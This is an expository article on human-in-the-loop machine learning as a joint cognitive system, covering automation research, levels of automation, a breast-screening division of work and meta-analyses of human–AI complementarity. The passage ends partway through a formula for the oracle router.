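# Human-in-the-loop machine learning as a joint cognitive system: designing and testing the division of judgement between people and models

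## What a joint cognitive system is

A joint cognitive system is a combination of people and machines that an analyst treats as one unit. The unit does cognitive work, such as diagnosis or planning, and the analyst judges it by what it achieves. Researchers who studied cockpits and industrial control rooms developed the idea in the early 1980s. The idea applies with little change to machine learning, where a person and a model often contribute to the same decision.

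A radiologist reads chest scans for signs of cancer. Her hospital installs a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on past scans to label new ones "suspicious" or "clear". For each scan, the classifier produces a label and a score, and the radiologist looks at these and the scan itself before she decides whether to call the patient back. She and the classifier together are *the pair*. Anything the screen shows her from the model before she decides is *assistance*. The hospital could instead have the classifier decide the easy cases alone and hand the others to her. Handing over a case in this way is called *deferral*.

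To score these judgements, the hospital needs *ground truth*, the reference answer it compares each one with. For a suspicious scan this might be a biopsy result, and for a clear scan, two more years without cancer appearing. Ground truth is often less reliable than the name suggests. If the reference is the majority opinion of three senior radiologists, a classifier that agrees with the majority scores higher than a radiologist who correctly disagrees with it.

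The radiologist can misuse the classifier in opposite ways. She may accept a "clear" label on a scan where she would have spotted the tumour working alone. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over better evidence or one's own correct judgement. She may also dismiss a correct warning. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is hard because she does not know the true diagnosis when she decides.

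### Fitts's list

An obvious way to plan the radiologist's work is to list what people do well and what machines do well, and assign tasks accordingly. The classic version comes from air-traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), a group of ten psychologists planning research for a United States government board, asked in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* which functions human operators should perform and which machines should. Their answer became known as the Fitts list.

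| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including computation |
| Induction | Doing many things at once |
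| Judgement | |

Some of this is now out of date. The group's example of human pattern perception was a driver who recognises his own car in any light, under any amount of dust and from any angle. Engineers then had no instrument that could match him, but image classifiers now do this sort of thing routinely. Fitts and colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would one day build. A designer who works from such a list therefore has to keep updating it, which is inconvenient but hardly refutes the approach. The more serious problem is that the list rates people and machines separately, when a radiologist's accuracy on bare scans can differ from her accuracy on scans that already carry a label.

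Later critics have been a little hard on the 1951 report. Its psychologists doubted that people could monitor automatic machines and take over when these failed, and they recommended having machines monitor people instead. They noticed that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. They also wanted tests of whole systems. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, attribute to Fitts a remark that engineers have perfected machines and hardly tried to improve the worker. The remark is in the report's foreword, by Morris Viteles, who took it from an early nineteenth-century textbook to illustrate an outlook that he thought psychologists were abandoning. Hollnagel and Dekker's broader complaint that the method treats a person as one more component with a performance rating still holds.

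### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left to people after automation, mainly in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and has little support for any of them. Mostly the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

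Monitoring an automated process and taking over when it fails are both harder than they look. Skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may be a novice again, and has to take over just when the process is misbehaving and requires more skill than usual. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training, because it seldom needs help and its operators get little practice at controlling the process. Monitoring is hard because attention fades. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working.

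Another of Bainbridge's ironies is logical rather than psychological, and it applies most directly to machine learning. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check its decisions. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what grounds a human can accept or reject the computer's. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. A radiologist is in much the same position if the hospital bought the classifier because it finds cancers that she misses. But "impossible" seems too strong for the radiologist's case, because she and the classifier may make mistakes on different scans. She then has something to contribute even if she is wrong more often overall. Somebody has to measure, for each task, whether their mistakes do differ in this way.

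Not all of Bainbridge's ironies of automation apply to reading scans. A plant operator who takes over has to catch up with a process that is still changing, and operators on manual control would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A radiologist has the whole scan and can start again from scratch. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But she also reported a problem that could arise in any radiology department. In one study, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

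She calls the Fitts list "no longer sufficient", a view she credits to several earlier writers. The list leaves out how person and computer fit together, and how the person is to keep the skill and motivation that the arrangement depends on.

### Cognitive systems engineering

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed an alternative in the same year. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, a reprint of their 1983 paper), they describe a man-machine system by its cognitive functions and reject the practice of taking it apart as if it were a mechanism. They define a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and adapts, using knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. People are cognitive systems by this definition, and machines might be. Flach (2017), in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, quotes a passage in which they write that the man-machine system as a whole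 "is definitely a cognitive system".

The 1983 definition also required symbol manipulation. Their 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*, has a looser definition, quoted in a review by Bade (2008, *Cognitive systems*): a system that can change its behaviour with experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", which roughly means keeping order where disorder would otherwise grow. A classifier that has finished training fits neither definition comfortably, since it learns nothing from new scans. This does not matter much, because the definition has to fit the pair, and a pair that includes a radiologist plainly adapts.

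The founders of cognitive systems engineering meant the name to be read as the engineering of cognitive systems, in which the radiologist and the classifier are designed as a pair. Flach relays Hollnagel's explanation that the name has caused some confusion because it can also be read as systems engineering with some psychology added. On that reading, the radiologist is a component with known weaknesses, and a good designer makes allowances for them. The founders' reading makes the whole system the unit of analysis, so statements about the radiologist or the classifier matter for what they imply about the system.

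Hollnagel and Dekker argue that a machine can replace part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged only where the parts do not interact. They call the assumption that machines are neutral in this way the substitution principle. They cite a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to prepare the display before every operation by plugging in the cables, labelling the channels, zeroing the sensors, assigning channels to a window with a fixed scale, and calling that window up. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, though they had to rebuild it each time. The classifier also gives the radiologist new work of this kind. She has to decide whether to look at the score before or after the scan, and to remember which sorts of scan it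 tends to get wrong.

It also follows that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. Woods illustrated this in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) with an imaginary expert system, a program built to give expert advice. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program requires. The program offers a solution, and the user may ask for a justification before accepting or overriding it. The designers have put all their effort into making the solutions usually correct. The user only fetches data and filters out bad answers, and has no part in the reasoning between. Woods quotes a similar complaint from integrated-circuit design. The layout program does nearly the whole job but leaves five wires unconnected, and the engineer who must finish it does not know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to think the problem through from the beginning.

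The user of such a system is also responsible for the outcome but in practice can only say yes or no, which Woods calls a double bind. A user may escape it by finding reasons to reject everything, or may stop overriding altogether because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. The person's judgement adds nothing in either case, and the pair may do worse than the machine alone.

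The expert system was hypothetical, and Woods admitted that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another party's solutions. But his mathematical analyses of an automatic detector followed by a human decision maker showed that the pair could do much better or much worse than the detector alone. The result depended mostly on how readily the detector raised an alarm and on the person's workload and monitoring strategy. Even a sensitive detector quickly lost its value as evidence for the person if it was biased towards or against alarms. A developer can therefore improve a model's own performance without improving the pair's decisions.

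Flach goes further, and overstates the case, by claiming that the success of the whole depends on emergent properties that nobody can discover in any component. If the radiologist and the classifier both miss the same tumour, no way of choosing between their answers will find it. Their separate records therefore set limits on the pair's performance, though they do not determine how well the pair will perform within those limits.

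### From the model's accuracy to the quality of decisions

In machine learning, "human in the loop" means that a person's judgement is part of how a model learns or of how an organisation makes a decision with it. A radiologist is in the loop when she labels old scans to train a classifier, and again when she reviews the classifier's output on a new scan. The term applies whether or not her involvement does any good.

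Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on medical scans by holding back some scans during training, running the finished model on them and counting how often its output matches the ground truth. Testing a joint cognitive system involves giving the same scans to radiologists, with the assistance they would have at work, and scoring their final decisions. Woods made this change of criterion explicit in 1985, when he defined the system as the human and the machine combined, and an effective system as one that performs better than either could alone.

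There are two standards for the joint performance of a person and a model. The easier one, *augmentation*, requires the pair to perform better than the person alone. The more demanding one, *complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, requires the pair to perform better than either does alone. Suppose that on the same 1,000 scans a radiologist working alone is right on 80%, a classifier on 85%, and the pair on 83%. The pair shows augmentation because it beats the radiologist by three percentage points, but it does not show complementarity because it falls two points short of the classifier.

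These totals don't show how many individual answers changed. The classifier alone got 850 scans right, and the radiologist might have corrected 50 of its errors but overturned 70 of its correct answers, which gives 830. She alone got 800 right, and the classifier might have led her to the right answer on 90 scans she would have got wrong, but to a wrong answer on 60 she would have got right, which also gives 830. A researcher looking for automation bias would examine those 60 scans.

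The right comparison depends on what the hospital could do instead. If it could responsibly let the classifier decide alone, the comparison is with the classifier's 85%, and involving the radiologist means 20 fewer correct answers per thousand scans. If the law requires a doctor's decision, or patients insist on one, the hospital is choosing between 80% without the classifier and 83% with it, so the classifier is worth having. An announcement that a model "improves doctors' performance" is evidence only of augmentation.

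### Teammate or tool

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to call the machine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 against describing AI systems as teammates. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), he objects that the word leads users to expect something designers may be unable to deliver, leaving them deceived or disappointed. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and the person stays in control. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, regards AI systems as potential collaborators but accepts that the team metaphor could lead developers to build systems that people cannot control.

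Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book offers some support for the tool side. As Bade explains, they distinguish a machine that amplifies what an operator can do from one that interprets the world for the operator, who then sees the process only through the machine's account and may come to understand little else. They want designers to aim for amplification. For example, software that sharpens a faint shadow on a scan amplifies a radiologist's eyesight, while software that gives only a score replaces it if she stops looking at the scan.

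The National Academies report, which is mainly about military systems, instead supports treating AI systems as teammates. An infantry soldier relies on a helmet and a map but doesn't have to coordinate with them. People do have to coordinate with a machine that acts with some independence when their work and the machine's depend on each other, and this need grows as the machine becomes more capable. Designers who reject the word "teammate" may also neglect the extensive research on how human teams coordinate. A teammate doesn't have to resemble a person. Search-and-rescue teams, for example, include dogs, which search differently from people. The report acknowledges that AI systems at the time fell well short of being effective teammates, and it offers the idea as a standard to build towards.

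Shneiderman, Xu and the committee all want people in charge, and the committee says explicitly that being on a team does not imply equal standing. The practical disagreement is over how much initiative to build into the machine. If the classifier is a tool, the radiologist decides when to call up its score and where to set its threshold, and the same scan always gives the same output. If it is a teammate, it might reorder her worklist, interrupt when her reading conflicts with its own, or offer more help when she is busy. Each of these actions could catch a cancer, but each also makes the machine harder to predict. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that nobody knew how confused operators would be by displays that change without their instruction.

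A classifier that returns one score per scan is better described as a tool than as a teammate. It has almost none of the independence that the committee requires of a team member, so calling it a teammate only adds the expectations that Shneiderman warns about. The case for "teammate" is stronger for a system that selects which scans to handle itself and which to pass on, since the radiologist's work then depends on that selection. Under either name, the committee seems right that for a person and a system to do better together than either would alone, people must be able to understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its input, and control it in time. A developer cannot tell from the model's accuracy whether any of these conditions is met.

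## Deciding where human judgement enters the system

People's judgement can enter a machine-learning system when they label the training data, decide a case with the model, or check old decisions. A designer should start from the decision to be made, before anyone has chosen a model, to avoid leaving people with whatever work remains, as happens in Woods's imaginary expert system.

### Writing down the decision

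In breast screening, the decision is whether to call a woman back for more tests after a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. This involves checking that the images are clear enough to read, looking for suspicious areas, comparing the images with earlier mammograms and taking account of her medical history. The designer lists these tasks and notes which person or model has the information for each. A model that receives only today's images can't take account of a lump that the woman mentioned at her appointment. The radiologist can read about the lump in the notes, but has a long list of mammograms and perhaps a minute for each. Unlike an intensive-care team responding to an alarm, the screening unit doesn't need an answer within seconds, so it has time for a second reading or a discussion.

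The designer also needs the cost of each kind of error. Missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman, but needless recalls cause anxiety and fill up the clinic. If *p* is the probability that a woman has cancer, recalling her has the lower expected cost when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless recall).

This is equivalent to recalling her when *p* exceeds the harm of a needless recall divided by the sum of the two harms. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. A developer who aims only for the highest accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. If six women in a thousand have cancer, a model that recalls nobody is 99.4% accurate.

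Unless someone settles this ratio, the radiologist and the model may use different ones. She might recall every woman whose risk is above 2%, while the model flags only those above 5%. They would then disagree about a woman whose risk they both estimated at 3%, and an analyst could mistake this for a difference in skill. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) make this step the first design principle in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, where they argue that people should state the goals, trade-offs and ethical limits explicitly from the outset.

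### Labelling, active learning and auditing

Human judgement first enters the system when people label the training data. The labels determine what the model will treat as suspicious, so annotators strongly influence decisions they never see. A tired annotator's occasional slips do limited damage because they tend to average out over many scans. Shared misconceptions do more harm because they don't average out. If every annotator at a hospital regards some harmless pattern of calcium as suspicious, the model will learn to flag it. Labels can also record the wrong thing. If they record whether a radiologist recalled a woman, rather than whether she had cancer, the model learns to imitate radiologists, including their mistakes.

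One way to speed up labelling is to have the current model suggest labels for people to correct. Suppose a hospital does this for 10,000 old scans. The model gets 600 wrong, and the annotators correct 360 of these but miss the other 240. Without the suggestions, they might have made more mistakes, perhaps 400, but those would probably be scattered over all sorts of scans. The 240 cluster where the current model is weak, and the next model will learn them as correct labels. If the hospital labels its test scans in the same way, it will also mark the next model right for repeating these errors, so the measured accuracy won't reveal them. At the very least, people should label the test scans without seeing the model's suggestions.

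Active learning saves effort differently, by choosing which examples people label. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries about the examples it is currently most uncertain about. The developer trains a first model on a small labelled set and runs it on the unlabelled scans. A person labels the scans with the most uncertain results, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. A common measure of uncertainty is one minus the probability of the model's favoured label:

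*u*(*x*) = 1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is a scan and the maximum is over the possible labels *y*. Take three scans to which the model gives cancer probabilities of 0.03, 0.45 and 0.90. Their uncertainties are 0.03, 0.45 and 0.10, so the person labels the scan at 0.45. The idea is that a label the model already predicts with confidence would teach it little.

Choosing the scans the model is least certain about is only a guess at what it will learn most from, and it can fail. If the first labelled set contained no examples of a rare tumour, the model may give such tumours a probability of 0.03, and then nobody ever gets a request to label one. Active learning is therefore worst at correcting mistakes the model is confident about. Some scans are uncertain because the image is ambiguous, and the developer may spend expensive expert time on scans that experts can't classify either. The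 chosen scans are also unrepresentative, so the model's accuracy on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary patients. Having people label some randomly chosen scans as well gives the rare tumour a chance of turning up, and a separate random test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy.

At run time, a person can still change the outcome for the current patient, which an annotator cannot. She can add information that the model lacks and notice when a case is unlike the training data. The drawbacks are automation bias and the extra work of checking, and how serious they are depends heavily on the role the designer gives her.

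Auditing comes last. Reviewing a year of decisions can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as a model that misses cancers mainly in dense breast tissue. But an audit comes too late for the people already affected, and it often lacks evidence of what would have happened under a different decision. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so a model that turns away good customers can look excellent in the bank's records. The bank could find out by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, if it accepts losing some money. Retraining the model on audit findings or logged overrides is another form of labelling and carries the same risks.

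### Levels, gates and switches

The best-known description of run-time roles is a ten-level scale that dates back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

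A single level of automation can't describe most systems well, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of the job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a screening unit, software might fetch a woman's old images and the model might score the new ones, while the radiologist alone decides whether to recall her and a clerk sends the letter.

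*Algorithms in the court*, a study of people's views on the fairness of automation in judges' decisions, has a grid of this kind. When information acquisition has a low level of automation, the computer gathers and displays the data and offers filters. At the full level, it filters and prioritises the data without displaying any. A person who decides on material that a machine has already filtered may have less control than her position suggests, so a designer should fill in the acquisition row as carefully as the decision row.

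Baum and Laux think the ten-level scale conceals a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6. They compare the person to a gate at level 5, where nothing happens until she approves, and to a switch at level 6, where the machine goes ahead unless she stops it. They call human involvement *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and a person can prevent or change them. They reserve "human in the loop" for constitutive involvement and use "human on the loop" for corrective involvement, so their "in the loop" is narrower than the usual one in machine learning.

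When the radiologist is off sick, the mammograms pile up until she returns if she is a gate, but if she is a switch, the letters go out without anyone having looked. A gate can seem safer than it is, because a compulsory sign-off is still a gate when the person approves everything without reading it. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a gatekeeper who rubber-stamps, which matters for how lawmakers word a duty of human oversight.

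Corrective involvement can happen at different times. A radiologist might stop a letter before it goes out. An auditor might read the week's log and adjust the model for the following week. The hospital might also set limits in advance, such as a score above which the model may never clear a scan. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency too fast for a driver to intervene, though a person can choose beforehand how sensitive the brakes should be. Only the radiologist who stops the letter changes the outcome of a decision the model has already made.

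Baum and Laux separately distinguish judgement that a person forms independently of the machine from judgement that she forms through it. Whether she is a gate or a switch does not determine which kind she forms. The test is whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge may receive a risk score for a prisoner and weigh it alongside her own reading of the case. A surgeon whose augmented-reality display draws tissue boundaries onto the view of the patient could not reach the same judgement without the display. Baum and Laux call the judge's arrangement "complementary", but they don't mean that the judge and the score together outperform either alone.

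They place breast screening on the independent side, since the model flags likely abnormalities and the radiologist then reviews the image and the patient's history. By their test this is correct, because she could in principle have found the same abnormality without help. But that standard is too weak for a designer who wants her to check the model, because if she saw the flags first, she may never have searched the rest of the image. Independence can also weaken over time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who, after long use of an early-warning system, perceives risk as the system represents it, even when she overrides the system.

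### Interdependence analysis

These categories help describe an arrangement once someone has thought of it, and interdependence analysis helps a designer find one. It is part of coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for people working with robots. The designer breaks the work into subtasks and asks who could do each one and who could help. In Johnson's tables, green marks a party that can do the subtask alone, yellow one that can do it but not reliably, orange one that needs assistance, and red one that can't do it. Similar colours show whether a helper is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable.

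Wherever one party depends on another, the designer works out what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. If a radiologist relies on a model to find small tumours, she needs to see where it found something, know roughly what it tends to miss, and be able to rerun it or set its answer aside. These requirements become a specification for the screen and the software behind it.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that still relies on the method, describes the next steps: the designers choose which relationships to support, build that support, evaluate the result with user feedback and performance data, and repeat the process. Johnson's team from the Florida research institute IHMC designed its operator interface this way for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which people remotely guided robots through disaster-response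 tasks. The team came second, which is encouraging, but one team's placing can't show how much of the success came from the design method and how much from the robot.

Johnson and colleagues object to levels of automation because a level describes how much the machine does but not how the person and the machine depend on each other. Two models at level 4, where the machine suggests one answer, can leave a radiologist with quite different jobs. If the model displays only "recall", she has to search the whole image, but if it also circles a spot, she can check that spot in a few seconds. Software that rescores any area she circles gives the machine more to do and also gives her more control, whereas a single scale implies that the machine gains control only as the person loses it.

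Sheridan replied in 2018 that the levels were not intended as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He gave the United States road-safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that don't suit their context. This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2000 model, which he co-authored and which offers "an objective basis for deciding" what to automate and how far. A better defence of that model is that it rates the parts of the job separately, allows for the fact that automation changes people's work and creates new demands for coordination, and makes the effect on human performance the main test of a design.

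Levels of automation also yield a prediction that an experiment can refute, which an interdependence table does not. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that a system's degree of automation is greater when the machine works at a higher level and takes over later stages of the job. A higher degree is predicted to help more while the automation works and do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that a meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the prediction. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the system's state and coped worse when the automation failed.

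Few of those studies involved real operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction with professional crews in a nuclear-plant simulation and found no support for it. They describe a frustrating gap between such models and what happens in complex systems. Wickens and colleagues answer that the simulated failure was a valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures assisting the crews kept working. The experiment therefore did not test a failure of the automation. It also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition.

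The point about the valve only rebuts a counterexample. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces is an open question. Wickens (2017) had already conceded in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that the model needed both simplifying and elaborating to address some doubts about its value in design. A sensible designer might use levels of automation to estimate how badly people will cope when a machine-learning model fails, and interdependence analysis to decide what to build.

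### Dividing the work in breast screening

Suppose a unit screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 60 have cancer. Its model receives only today's images, returns a score and marks any suspicious areas. A simplified interdependence table might look like this.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What people must observe, predict or direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find suspicious areas | Radiologist and model, each with some misses | Each can catch some of the other's misses | The radiologist sees the model's marks and knows which tissue it reads badly |
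| Compare with earlier mammograms | Radiologist | Software can fetch the old images | The radiologist knows that the score ignores them |
| Weigh symptoms and history | Radiologist | Nobody | The unit can send a woman to the radiologist whatever her score |
| Choose whether to recall | Radiologist, or model without the history | Each can prompt a second look | The radiologist can overrule the model, and the unit can move its threshold |
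| Explain the decision | Radiologist | The model's marks can illustrate it | The radiologist knows what the marks refer to |

One way to divide the work is to have the radiologist read first. She examines the mammograms of all 10,000 women without seeing the model's score and records whether to recall each woman, so her first judgement is independent. If she decides against recall and the score is high, the model's marks appear and she looks again. This uses the model where the table suggests it can help most, in catching areas she missed. But it adds to her work, because she still reads every mammogram and looks at some twice.

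The unit could instead have the model read first. If the model clears the 6,000 lowest-scoring mammograms by itself and the radiologist reads the other 4,000 with its marks in view, she has 60% fewer to read. Each of the 4,000 still needs her decision, though the marks may influence it. For the 6,000, nobody compares earlier mammograms or considers symptoms, because only she can do either, so the model could clear a woman who has reported a lump. The unit can prevent this by sending every woman with symptoms to the radiologist regardless of score. The missing comparison is harder to fix, because the unit would have to obtain a model that reads earlier images or accept the loss.

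Someone also has to audit the cleared mammograms. If three of the 60 cancers are among the 6,000 and an auditor rereads a random 300, the sample has about a 14% chance of including any of them. Finding no cancers in the audit would therefore be weak evidence that none were missed. Records of cancers that doctors diagnose before the next screening round would be more informative, although they arrive months or years later.

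The table does not show which division finds more cancers. Based on the table alone, a unit with enough radiologists should probably have them read first, since that keeps every subtask covered. A unit with a long backlog may have to let the model read first, because late readings also cause deaths.

Gonzalez and colleagues' framework can help find functions that both divisions leave out. It sorts a team's thinking into reasoning, memory, attention and the coordination that connects these three. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, co-author Anita Williams Woolley suggests that organisations should stop thinking in terms of humans versus AI and design teams in which AI expands what people "can notice, remember, and reason through".

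The framework is better as a checklist than as a guide to dividing work between people and AI. It lists the strengths of AI beside those of people, much as the Fitts list did, and some of its entries will probably become outdated as quickly. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for complementarity comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They want people to keep ethical authority because a machine cannot bear responsibility, an argument that does not depend on people deciding more accurately.

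The model-first division leaves a gap in attention. Gonzalez and colleagues expect machines to scan consistently and people to be better at noticing odd signs that need context, but no person looks at the 6,000 mammograms the model clears in time to notice anything. If the radiologist reads first, the model at least catches some of what she misses when her attention lapses at the end of a long list.

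Neither division includes memory. Nobody is assigned to record which kinds of mammogram the model gets wrong, so every new radiologist would have to find out from her own cases. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend shared records that software organises and people verify. The unit could add a row for memory to the table and assign someone to update the record after each confirmed miss.

Under reasoning, the unit has to decide who sets the recall threshold, who reconsiders it when the clinic is full, and who is accountable for the result. If the model reads first, the radiologist can't reasonably answer for 6,000 mammograms that she never saw, so the unit must name someone who will.

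## Estimating whether the pair can beat the better of the two

A screening unit that has drawn up two ways of dividing the work still doesn't know whether either would find more cancers than the radiologist or the model alone. Researchers have published hundreds of relevant experiments, mostly on tasks much simpler than reading mammograms. On average, people do better with a model than without one, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The results vary too much for a designer to rely on the average, but a few hundred cases from the task itself are enough to estimate the possible gain roughly before anyone builds the system.

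### The experimental record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the model alone and the two together performed. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups relative to the spread of individual scores:

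*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two groups' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and *J* is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If people average 76% with a model and 70% without it, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about 0.6. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

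On average, the pair showed augmentation, performing better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but not complementarity, because it performed worse than the better single source (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score about six points above people alone and two points below the better source.

The average *g* against the better source was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between these figures is statistically significant, but only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and their true average could easily be zero.

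It mattered more which side was stronger. Where people alone beat the model alone, the pair beat both, with *g* = 0.46. Where the model was stronger, the pair fell short of it, with *g* = −0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experimental design on several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
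| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. That may be right, but arithmetic also explains part of the pattern. When people are stronger than the model, the pair only has to beat people alone, whereas when the model is stronger, the pair first has to make up the whole difference between them. The model raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by 9 on the birds, but people had started 18 points behind the model on the reviews, so the pair still did worse than the model alone.

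These experiments predate current models, and most used fairly simple classifiers. The same three researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds, reads and codes new studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report much the same pattern from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pair did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

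Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the model alone, so the other 397 can't show complementarity. Pairs also compared more favourably with the better of the two when people and the model handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for dividing work deliberately, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

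*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had access to it.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most participants in the older experiments had little chance to find out when the model was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined how the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had set up their tasks. Typically, a participant attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without learning the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition with outcome feedback, meaning participants were told the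 correct answer after each case.

The pair's *g* against the better source was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the model also explained its answers. In those cases, *g* was 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which answers were right.

Berger and colleagues object with good reason to treating −0.23 as a limit on what pairs can achieve, but their evidence that feedback would raise that figure is weaker. The 0.3 comes from 24 effect sizes and has a 95% credible interval of −0.18 to 0.48, and the overall intervals for feedback and no feedback also include zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better models. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the result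 is correlational and call for an experiment to test it.

Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the settings that need it most. A radiologist who judges a woman's scan to be clear may wait two years to learn whether that judgement was right. The hospital could let radiologists practise on old scans with known outcomes, which is closer to the conditions Berger and colleagues recommend than their ordinary work is.

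### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

How much a pair could gain depends on how often each side is right when the other is wrong. Let *H* = 1 when the person's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *A* do the same for the model's answer. The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which the person is right and the model is wrong:

Ω = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0).

The *risk* is the share in which the model is right and the person is wrong:

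*R* = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 1).

Now imagine a rule that picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. This *oracle router* can't exist, because it would need to know the answers already, but it sets the ceiling for any rule that only chooses between the two. It is right whenever the model is right, and also in the cases that make up the opportunity. Equally, it is right whenever the person is right, and also in the cases that make up the risk. Its accuracy is therefore

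*O* = Pr(*A* = 1) + Ω = Pr(*H* = 1) + *R*.

So the oracle gains Ω over the model and *R* over the person. The better source is the one it improves on less, so the largest possible gain over the better source is

*G* = min(Ω, *R*).

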